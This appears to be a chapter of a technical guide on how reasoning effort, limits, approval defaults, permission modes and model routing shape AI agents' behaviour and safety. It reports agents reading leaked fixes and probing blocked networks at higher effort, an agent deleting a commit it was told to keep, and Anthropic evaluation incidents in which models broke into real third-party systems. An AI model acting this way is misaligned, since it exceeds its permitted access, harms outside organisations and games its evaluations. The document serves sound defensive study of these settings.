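Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort levels on four benchmarks. Two consist of mathematics and science questions. In the other two, an agent performs tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench) or a code repository (SWE-Bench Pro). They kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same across effort levels.

Higher reasoning effort usually increased the number of tasks a model solved. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49% of tasks at low effort and 71% at the highest level tested. But all eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at their highest level that they had solved at their lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 76 to 73 out of 89 when it went from the second-highest level to the highest, because it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before.

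Most of these losses could be luck, because each agent attempted each task only once per level. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task at both levels, it will solve it at the lower level and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance. They also analysed another benchmark with four runs per task and counted a loss only if all four runs failed at the higher level. In one comparison between levels, Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7. Chance could explain these losses too, since a task with a 30% success rate at both levels would count as lost about 18% of the time. The evidence suggests that a higher setting doesn't guarantee success on a task that a lower one solved, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning made the model worse at those tasks.

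The increase in cost is much clearer. Among tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the number of calls to the model nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it cost more than four times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

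Zeng and colleagues found a similar limit with Kimi K3. Its success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high, but the maximum setting brought no measurable improvement. Between high and maximum, 81% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. When they reconstructed the results of this method from recorded runs, it did at least as well as always using the highest effort, for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. In a separate comparison, two attempts at the highest effort did even better but cost more. The method also needs a reliable check and a clean state for the retry. A benchmark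 can reset its test environment, but an agent that has sent a customer the wrong refund can't start over.

### How effort changes an agent's actions

Effort also changes what an agent tries to do, and this finding matters more for safety. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the repository's history could contain the official fix for the bug. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted network access. The agent still tried to find answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at the highest, but the restrictions blocked these attempts. Its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

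Looking up an existing fix is often sensible in ordinary programming and isn't misconduct in itself. But an operator who raises reasoning effort to get better code may also get an agent that searches more widely and contacts more outside systems. The operator would see the higher success rate but might not notice how the agent achieved it.

Some of the extra effort goes into checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. More checking did not always prevent mistakes. In one task to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit it was supposed to preserve. Its run at lower effort passed. A single pair of runs can't establish that the extra effort caused the error.

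Zeng and colleagues sorted Kimi K3's reasoning and actions into eight categories and found that the change depended on the task. The largest increase in its reasoning was in verification on software tasks, information retrieval in simulated customer service, and interpretation of tool output on two benchmarks of general tool use. The number of turns increased on software tasks but hardly changed in customer service.

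More turns give an unwanted action more chances to occur. If each call carried an independent 1% risk, the increase from 14.7 to 28.4 calls would raise the risk for the whole task from about 14% to 25%. Extra reasoning might lower the risk per call, but neither study measured that.

### When effort makes little difference

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning problem. On arithmetic, average reasoning length was almost the same at every level. It varied more on harder logic problems, but still much less than it varied between tasks. They conclude that the setting sets an upper limit on reasoning, and that training largely determines how much reasoning a model uses. They also cite Vankov and colleagues, who found that effort level had almost no effect on the larger model's accuracy in five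 of six tasks.

Sun and colleagues conclude the opposite, that effort acts as a multiplier on computation rather than a ceiling. Both studies could be right about their own cases, because their experiments differ. Hu and Wang used short problems with no tools, on two models from one family. A model that needs only a few lines of reasoning to do a sum gains little from a larger allowance, whereas an agent working in a repository can always read another file or run another test. A team that tests the effort setting on short questions could therefore conclude that it is harmless when it would make a large difference to their agent.

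Switching reasoning on or off can have a much greater effect than moving between levels. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found that they refused harmful prompts far less often with reasoning on. This weakness seems to come from how developers trained the models, because further training to decide whether to refuse before reasoning largely removed it. On one benchmark, the share of harmful prompts that the 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse fell from 66.0% to 5.4%. The result is a reason to test refusals with reasoning both on and off, but it doesn't establish that reasoning weakens refusals in frontier models.

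### Which settings matter for safety

Raising an open model's temperature above 1 warrants a safety review, because the evidence that temperature weakens refusals is strongest in that range. Below 1, temperature mainly affects consistency and text quality, though a rare action can still matter over a long run. Top-p and top-k can make rare actions less frequent, but they are poor safeguards because they filter by probability alone. Changing any of these three settings has no effect on a hosted model that ignores them.

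Choosing between neighbouring effort levels is mostly a decision about cost, speed and success rate. Moving from the lowest level to the highest, or turning reasoning on or off, calls for new safety tests on the agent's real tasks, because it can change which files the agent reads and which systems it tries to reach. Those tests should record the agent's actions as well as the final result, since GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate alone would not have shown that it was copying fixes.

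None of these settings can forbid an action. The network restrictions in Sun and colleagues' experiment held at every effort level, even as the share of tasks with attempted lookups rose more than sevenfold.

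## Limits and permission settings

Temperature and reasoning effort change what a model is likely to propose, while limits and permission settings determine what the harness does with those proposals. A limit stops a run, reply or command after a set number of steps, tokens or attempts, or a set amount of time or money. A permission setting determines which actions the harness carries out. Developers often set limits to control cost, but limits also affect the state in which an agent leaves its work.

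### What a limit leaves behind

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to a new payment library, and the harness allows it 100 steps, where a step is one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow. The agent spends 96 steps editing files and starts the tests at step 97. The tests fail, and the harness stops the agent partway through a repair. The shop's code now mixes two libraries and doesn't work. Edits and tests count equally toward the limit, and agents tend to test last, so a tight limit cuts testing first.

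*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists eight ways an agent's turn can end, including a normal finish, a user's stop, a step limit, a spending cap and a final failure. Joshi argues that the harness should record exactly one reason for each ending and show it to the user unless the turn finished normally. Otherwise a failed run can look like a successful one. Joshi's own harness displayed and stored a reply as complete although the connection had closed without a finish signal. It failed 14 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist and passed 11, and the other 5 were not tested. No second person checked those verdicts, but they show that such faults occur even when a harness's builder is looking for them.

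Faults like these can also disable a limit or a check. If one path through the agent's loop skips the step counter, a run on that path never reaches its step limit. If an unusual exit skips the scripts that normally run at the end of a turn, and one of those scripts scans for leaked passwords, the scan would miss the runs that went wrong.

A cap on reply length can cut off a tool call partway through. A command to delete `/srv/shop/cache` could then become a command to delete `/srv/shop`. The harness should discard an incomplete call instead of running the part that arrived.

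Agents can exceed a spending cap because the harness can't determine the exact price of a reply until the model has produced it. Suppose ten agents share a cap of $20 and have spent $19.50. If each starts a $1 request before the harness records any of the others, the total reaches $29.50. Reserving an estimated amount before each request would prevent most of the overshoot, but it would sometimes stop agents before they reach the cap.

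Shorter runs give an unwanted action fewer chances to occur. In the earlier example, where each step carries an independent 0.09% risk, limiting a run to 100 steps instead of 200 would reduce its total risk from 17% to about 9%. But the limit would also stop many useful runs before their final checks.

### Timeouts and retries

*MASTA* (2026) describes a group of agents that write models of security protocols and check them with Tamarin, a verification program. Each check can run for up to 300 seconds and each task for up to 3,600. Of 1,567 checks, 29 (1.85%) ran out of time, and these timeouts occurred in 14 of the 149 tasks. No task used all its time.

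After a timeout, the agent usually revises its model and runs the check again. The time limit therefore pushes the agent towards models that Tamarin can check in five minutes. The revised model may be cleaner, but it could also be faster to check because it leaves out a difficult part of the protocol. If timeouts persist, another agent reviews the history and decides whether the work is heading in the right direction.

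The two limits also depend on each other. The task budget allows for 12 checks that time out. If someone raised the limit per check to 1,800 seconds without changing the task budget, two stuck checks would use it up.

Retry limits multiply when several layers of software each have one. Suppose the library that contacts the model tries each request three times, the harness calls the library up to three times, and a scheduler starts the failed task up to three times. The software then sends a dead server 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. With a one-minute timeout on each, the operator learns of the failure after 27 minutes, though the first request timed out after one. Joshi recommends a single limit for each episode of failure.

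Retrying after a timeout can also repeat an action that already succeeded, because a timeout means only that the harness received no answer in time. If a payment server issues a refund and its confirmation arrives late, a retry pays the customer twice. With one late confirmation per 1,000 refunds, an agent that handles 5,000 refunds a month would pay about five customers twice in that time. Shortening the timeout to make the agent feel faster would increase that number.

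Developers usually prevent this by attaching a unique key to each refund, so that the server can detect a repeat. Joshi also recommends that a harness log such an action before running it. If the harness crashes and restarts, the log shows that the action may already have taken place.

### When nobody answers an approval request

A default setting determines whether the harness approves a permission request, refuses it or keeps waiting when nobody answers in time. Suppose a maintenance agent running overnight finds the disk nearly full at 2:00 and asks for permission to delete last month's backups so that tonight's will fit. The engineer on call has 30 minutes to answer but is asleep, so the harness applies the default at 2:30.

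When a control cannot produce a decision, it fails open if the action goes ahead and fails closed if it does not. Approving at 2:30 fails open, and the agent deletes backups that no person has considered. Refusing fails closed, so the old backups survive but tonight's is missing. Waiting also protects the old backups, but the job stalls until morning. Codex also fails open when it cannot download managed requirements, because it continues without them.

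Most published guidance favours failing closed. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, recommends denying an action when its approval request times out. For actions that the system has paused to gather more context, it requires denial by default and forbids failing open. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to "fail closed when review is unavailable". Joshi holds that an approval request should never be resolved automatically, and found that four of five harnesses tested on this point wait indefinitely for an answer.

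*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives developers more options. After a timeout, the system can notify the user again, abort, or proceed with a safe default. Someone has to choose that default in advance. For the overnight job, it might be writing the new backup to another disk.

Refusing an action can do more harm than allowing it. If the agent had asked to disconnect a server that was leaking customer data, failing closed would let the leak continue until morning. Developers can set the default for each kind of action according to which mistake they could repair afterwards. Exceptions that fail open should be narrow, because they make an action easiest to carry out when nobody is watching.

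*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design in which the system saves a call that needs approval and lets the agent work on other tasks in the meantime. After approval, the system resumes the saved call with the same parameters, so the agent cannot change the request between the approval and the action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* also requires any action that depends on a paused one to wait.

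Saving the parameters does not help if circumstances have changed. By 8:30, tonight's backup has failed, and last month's may be the newest good copy. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control system that records a person's approval of an action, then evaluates the action again under the current rules and conditions before it can run. This second check would stop the deletion if a rule required a recent backup. A careful design could both save the parameters and repeat the evaluation.

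The harness also needs to give the model the reason an action didn't happen. If a timeout looks like an ordinary error, the agent may request approval again every half hour, and by 8:00 the engineer has 13 identical requests. Operators of unattended agents can avoid this by choosing a mode that never waits for approval, such as Claude Code's `dontAsk`, which denies any action that would otherwise need it.

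### Allow, ask and deny rules

Permission rules determine whether the harness runs a request, refuses it or refers it to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes applying deny rules first, then allow rules, and referring any remaining requests to a person.

Suppose a team allows every `git` command but denies `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. The agent can run `git status` without approval. The harness checks deny rules first, so it blocks `git push` even though the allow rule also matches. If it checked allow rules first, it would run the push. Neither rule covers `npm install`, so the harness prompts the user for approval. The order matters even more when a harness merges rules from several files, because checking deny rules first lets a deny rule in one file override an allow rule in another.

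An approval mode changes how the harness treats a whole class of requests, such as file edits. The possible responses to a request vary by product. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions offers only allow and deny, while Cursor's administrators can also choose a warning or an additional verification step.

People who see too many approval prompts start approving them by reflex, so asking about every action does not give the most protection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests three tiers, in which the agent reads and searches freely, notifies the user about recoverable actions, and waits for approval before irreversible ones such as sending money. Actions can be hard to sort this way. For example, the guide puts sending an email in the recoverable tier, although the sender usually can't take it back.

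The guide also suggests that teams consider automatically approving any type of action that users always approve. This is risky if approval fatigue is common, because a user who reads every request and agrees leaves the same record as one who approves them all unread. A perfect approval rate could mean that the action is safe or that users are approving requests without reading them.

Rules and modes apply to requests. A sandbox limits what a command can reach once the harness has let it run. The account that the agent uses imposes a further limit, since a database will reject a deletion from an account that can only read. An action therefore succeeds only if all three of these conditions hold:

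- the rules allow the request, or a person approves it;
- the sandbox lets the command reach its target;
- the agent's credentials permit the operation.

### What the modes of Gemini CLI permit

An agent can often achieve the same result through several actions, so blocking one of them may not prevent the result. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) therefore audited outcomes instead of commands. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and looked for the smallest group of participants that could bring about each one. The participants are the agent, the user and, in some configurations, a second language model that reviews actions.

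Each configuration has two measures. System authority is the share of the 599 outcomes that are possible. Authority separation is the average size of the smallest group needed for each possible outcome. A separation of 1 means that the agent can bring about every possible outcome alone.

They applied these measures to eight configurations of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, covering four modes, each with and without the reviewing model. The table shows outcome counts. The column for the agent alone was calculated by subtraction, and the 7 for Plan and the figures in the last column were inferred from the published authority scores.

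| Mode | Possible | Need the user | Agent alone | Agent alone, with reviewing model on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 552 | 473 | 79 | 11 |
| Auto-edit | 552 | 382 | 170 | 11 |
| Yolo | 552 | 7 | 545 | 11 |
| Plan | 76 | 7 | 69 | 11 |

Switching from Default to Yolo adds no new outcomes, but it lets the agent reach 466 existing ones without the user, and separation falls from 1.857 to 1.013. Plan removes the shell, and with it most ways of getting anything done. The agent can still reach almost as many outcomes alone in Plan (69) as in Default (79). Most of the outcomes Plan removes are ones a user could have approved, which is useful protection if the user tends to approve by reflex.

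The reviewing model takes part in nearly every outcome but makes none of them impossible. Yolo with review has a separation of 1.993, higher than the 1.857 for Default without review. The higher score does not make Yolo with review the safer choice, because the measure counts even a careless reviewer as a full participant, and in Yolo both participants are usually language models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that people also accept most permission prompts.

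Across products, mode names are a poor guide to what an agent can do. Plan mode in OpenCode, another coding agent, restricts the file-editing tool but leaves the shell available. It permits the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, and the agent can achieve all of them alone. In Codex, Full Access raises the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but it removes the reviewer requirement for 279 outcomes.

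The audit also shows why a sandbox matters behind an approval rule. In both Codex and OpenCode, the researchers found that the check on individual commands could miss some that should have gone to a reviewer. Codex's sandbox still blocked deletions outside the project unless a reviewer agreed, but OpenCode had no sandbox around its shell, so the agent could make such deletions without approval.

These results cover what could happen in particular versions of each product, not how often it happens or how much harm it does. Trivial and disastrous outcomes count equally. The number of possible outcomes is a minimum, because the researchers may have missed some routes. The figures also assume fixed settings, and an agent that could edit its own rules or limits might do more.

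### Broad grants in public repositories

Kapner and colleagues also measured how often developers publish very broad permissions. Their September 2026 scan covered 3,171 public repositories, of which 2,660 were the agent set-ups mentioned earlier and 511 were collections of skills (reusable instructions that may include scripts).

In 67 set-ups (2.5%), the settings contained a broad execution grant, such as the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which lets an agent run any Python program without asking. The overall rate is low partly because most of the repositories had no settings file or hooks where the scanner could find such a grant. Among the 533 set-ups that had a settings file or hooks, the rate was 12.6%.

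Another 3.8% of set-ups (101) contained a skill that approved a broad set of tools in advance, as did 3.7% of the collections. In Claude Code, that approval ends with the user's next message, and ask and deny rules still apply. But a grant in a settings file lasts until someone removes it. Counting both kinds, 165 set-ups (6.2%) had at least one broad grant.

The scanner originally misclassified wildcard grants for `find`, a file-search program, as permission to run anything, because `find` has an option that starts other programs. But according to Claude Code's documentation, a wildcard grant does not automatically approve that option or the one that deletes files. The team's script for checking the scanner contained the same mistake, so the two produced matching results. The correction removed 62 findings and took 16 repositories out of the execution-grant category.

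The effect of a setting can also change between versions. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored a project-level setting that used to turn off permission prompts. The same line in a repository would therefore have been a serious security risk before that version and harmless from then on.

The scan recorded only the permissions declared in each set-up, so it could not show whether a sandbox, an organisation's policy or a user's own settings restricted them. A broad grant may also be deliberate and sensible, for example on a disposable test machine with no credentials. The 2.5% figure is the share of these set-ups that deserve a closer look, rather than the share that are dangerous.

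### The open network connection in Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed a permission failure with real consequences. In the evaluations, a model was supposed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test environment had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran it.

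Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, the model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

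The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic began its review only on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It said that checking every internet path before the evaluations and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The prompt described a boundary that the network did not enforce. This false description may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it revised that view, concluding that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly to complete their task. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments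 had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic also tested how much the wording of a boundary matters. It restarted one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, from points in its original run and changed what the model saw. With nothing changed, the model engaged with the real system in about 69% of the reruns. With extra evidence that the target was a real business, the rate was 67%. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

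These results support a rule Anthropic had announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". But the rerun test covered only one model in one situation. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A prompt instruction is therefore worth including, but it can't replace a closed network.

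The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which a limit ended the run. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to abort, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime gained access to a third party's systems. The session ended only when the model used up its token budget. A smaller budget might have stopped it sooner, but a working abort command could have ended the run before the model reached the third party's systems.

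METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. For now, the details come from Anthropic, whose first review missed the January case. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

Anthropic has acknowledged relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to block internet access by default, verify the configuration before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and use a monitor that ends any run outside the permitted scope. A simple script can verify the configuration by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. If it succeeds, the evaluation does not start.

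## Model routing and fallback

A routing rule decides which model or server handles each request. An agent sends a new request at every step, so its model can change partway through a task. The harness applies the same permission rules to every model, but what the agent tries to do depends heavily on the model.

Routing by cost sends each request to the cheapest model that seems good enough, and routing by difficulty reserves the stronger model for harder requests, so one rule often does both. Routing by load spreads requests over many servers that are supposed to behave identically. Routing by availability sends a request to a backup model when the first choice is down or the user has reached a usage limit. Routing by safety sends a dangerous-looking request to a model less able to help with it, or a sensitive conversation to a model better at handling it. A fallback is a switch to another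 model because the first is unavailable or a safety check has blocked the request.

### A score and a threshold

A simple router gives each request x a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold t:

use the stronger model if s(x) ≥ t, and the weaker model otherwise.

The score could come from a small model that predicts how likely the weaker model is to fail. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day and the predictions are accurate, so the weaker model fails on 30% of the requests that score 0.3. The stronger model fails a fifth as often on the same requests. Each request costs 1 cent on the weaker model and 10 cents on the stronger one. The day's requests have these scores:

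| Score | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The operator then has a choice of thresholds:

| Threshold | Share sent to the weaker model | Daily cost | Daily failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | $370 | 820 |
| 0.4 | 85% | $235 | 1,180 |
| 0.6 | 95% | $145 | 1,580 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the weaker model fails on 550 of its 7,000 requests and the stronger model on 270 of its 3,000. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts the cost by 61% and nearly doubles the failures. All the extra failures are among the 2,500 requests that move from the stronger model to the weaker one, whose failure rate rises from 7.6% to 38%. The other 7,500 requests go to the same model as before, so a customer who sends mostly easy requests would not notice the change.

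Real scores are less accurate than these, especially for agents. "Fix the failing test" could take a one-character change or a week of redesign, and the router has to choose a model before anyone knows which. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose lab studies routing, says that perfecting a router can be as hard as building a recommendation system on Amazon's scale. He still expects routing to last, partly because it lets vendors keep using older models. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, says another advantage is that a vendor can upgrade one model in the group without disturbing the rest. This also means that part of the system an agent runs on can change while the system's name stays the same.

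### What a model's name identifies

The vendor controls what a model's name in a request refers to. In August 2025, "GPT-5" in ChatGPT covered a fast main model, a reasoning model, smaller versions of both, and a "pro" version of the reasoning model. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, "GPT-6" covered three models: Sol for paying customers, Luna on the Free and Go plans, and Astra for the Pro reasoning option, so two people comparing their experiences of GPT-6 may have used different models.

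A conversation can also continue after its model is retired. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations moved to GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That month OpenAI also made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, although they could not select the mini model themselves. Codex had earlier instead offered users the choice of switching to a smaller model when they reached 90% of their five-hour limit.

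One model can also have two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations with the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone, with extra safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 84.3%. Anthropic attributes Fable's slightly lower scores on certain benchmarks to those safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

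An operator who wants to know which model an agent used should log the model named in each response as well as the one in the request. Anthropic's API, for example, reports a server-side fallback in the response. Such a log misses any substitution the vendor doesn't declare, which only outside tests could detect.

### ChatGPT's router, August to December 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. It replaced a menu of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a "very confusing mess".

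Altman wrote on August 8 that GPT-5's router, the "autoswitcher", had been out of service for part of the previous day, its first in use, and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the post. Altman also announced changes to the router's decision boundary and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. People who tried GPT-5 during the failure were partly judging a broken router, since the reasoning model had not become worse.

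OpenAI had also withdrawn the older models without notice, so chats begun with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5. Many users were attached to GPT-4o and complained. Altman agreed to bring it back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 it was in the menu for all paying users, as Willison (2025) recorded in updates to his post.

Altman published figures on August 10 showing that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). These are shares of users rather than requests. They also don't separate people whom the router sent to a reasoning model from those who chose one themselves, so the router may have caused only part of the increase.

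In September, OpenAI began using the router for safety too. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. It chose the model separately for each message, so someone talking to GPT-4o could get one reply from another model and the next from GPT-4o again. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users had to suspect a switch before they would ask.

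On October 3, five days after Willison posted Turley's statement, OpenAI began routing conversations with users in distress to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model. It had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better in these conversations and judged that it now did as well as the reasoning model. The same message could therefore go to the slower reasoning model one week and GPT-5 Instant the next, even if the user had selected the same model both times.

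On December 11, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for users on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. They got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select reasoning from a menu. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes OpenAI's release note, which gave the aim as "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, gives two other reasons. Reasoning cost more, and an unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that Free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience.

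Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. For everyone else, removing it changed how ChatGPT handled hard questions and also ended a safety measure, the special routing of conversations that showed signs of distress. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks, which may well be a good reason. Still, the case shows why developers need to check what else depends on a routing rule before they remove it.

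Users later gained some control. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described a setting that turned automatic switching on or off.

### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing fault that made Claude Sonnet 4's answers worse even though every request reached the requested model. The fault occurred in 2025, while the company was preparing some servers for conversations of up to 1 million tokens.

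1. On August 5, a routing error began sending some ordinary short requests to the servers configured for long conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.
2. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of requests over servers. The change unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-conversation servers.
3. On August 31, in the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, twenty times the original share.
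4. On September 4, Anthropic deployed corrected routing logic. The fix reached all of its own platform by September 16 and Amazon Bedrock by September 18.

Load balancing is normally harmless because the servers are interchangeable. Once some servers gave worse answers, adjusting the balance had the same effect as raising the threshold in the earlier example, without requiring any change to the model's weights or any customer's settings.

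About 30% of the Claude Code users who were active during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. Suppose a session has 20 requests and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted. If the router chose a server afresh each time, about 15% of sessions would contain a misrouted request, usually just one. If every request followed the first, only 0.8% of sessions would be affected, but all 20 requests in those sessions would be misrouted. That is probably worse for an agent than a single poor reply, because each step builds on the last. Sticky routing also leaves a few users with a consistently worse agent while most of their colleagues see nothing wrong.

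Misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Two other faults overlapped with this one, so routing may not explain every complaint. Anthropic stated in its postmortem that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The postmortem contains no evidence to the contrary, but a customer who got worse answers could not have known whether the cause was accidental or deliberate.

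### Safety fallback at OpenAI and Anthropic

A safety router sends requests with a high risk score to a weaker model, the opposite of the rule for difficult requests. OpenAI introduced such a rule in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks.

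When the rerouting began, users saw a notice of a switch only in an early test version of Codex's command-line program, though OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days. Users could see which model had responded in the API request logs. Many of the checks applied to whole accounts rather than single requests, so a security researcher could presumably lose GPT-5.3-Codex for unrelated work too. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

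Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* sets out what happens when one of them flags a request:

| Subject of the classifier | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Development of frontier language models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
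| Extracting the model's private reasoning | Blocks the request | Blocks the request |

In Anthropic's own applications, including Claude Code, the user sees a notice after a fallback, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The flagged text is still in the conversation after the switch, so it may trigger another fallback.

These rules are easier to follow in a chat than in a long agent run. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an old malware report in a repository could switch an agent to another model during a harmless task. Rare false flags, like rare unwanted actions, add up over a long run. After one fallback, the agent would do the rest of the work on the weaker model unless someone switched it back. If the user had turned off automatic switching, an overnight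 run would stop and wait.

Anthropic's API doesn't switch models unless the developer configures it to. When a request is blocked, the API returns a stop reason with the status code 200, which normally means success. A harness that checks only the status code could treat a refusal as a finished reply. Developers who configure a fallback should test their agent on both models, since the weaker one will be finishing tasks that the other model started.

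Anthropic can also move the boundary between flagged and permitted requests. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that a precise classifier would take longer to build. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Customers whose requests were no longer flagged then got answers from Fable 5 instead of the weaker model, without changing anything themselves. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no figure for how many the classifier missed.

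### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it told users about fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology but planned to handle one other subject in secret. The 319-page system card contained a passage on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building systems for large training runs or designing AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved it. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make Fable 5 less effective by methods such as these:

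- modifying the prompt that the model receives;
- applying steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity while it runs;
- using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights to change how the model behaves.

A detection system would determine whether a customer got the ordinary Fable 5 or a weakened version under the same name. This was not, strictly speaking, routing to another model, but for the customer it would be much the same as an undisclosed fallback.

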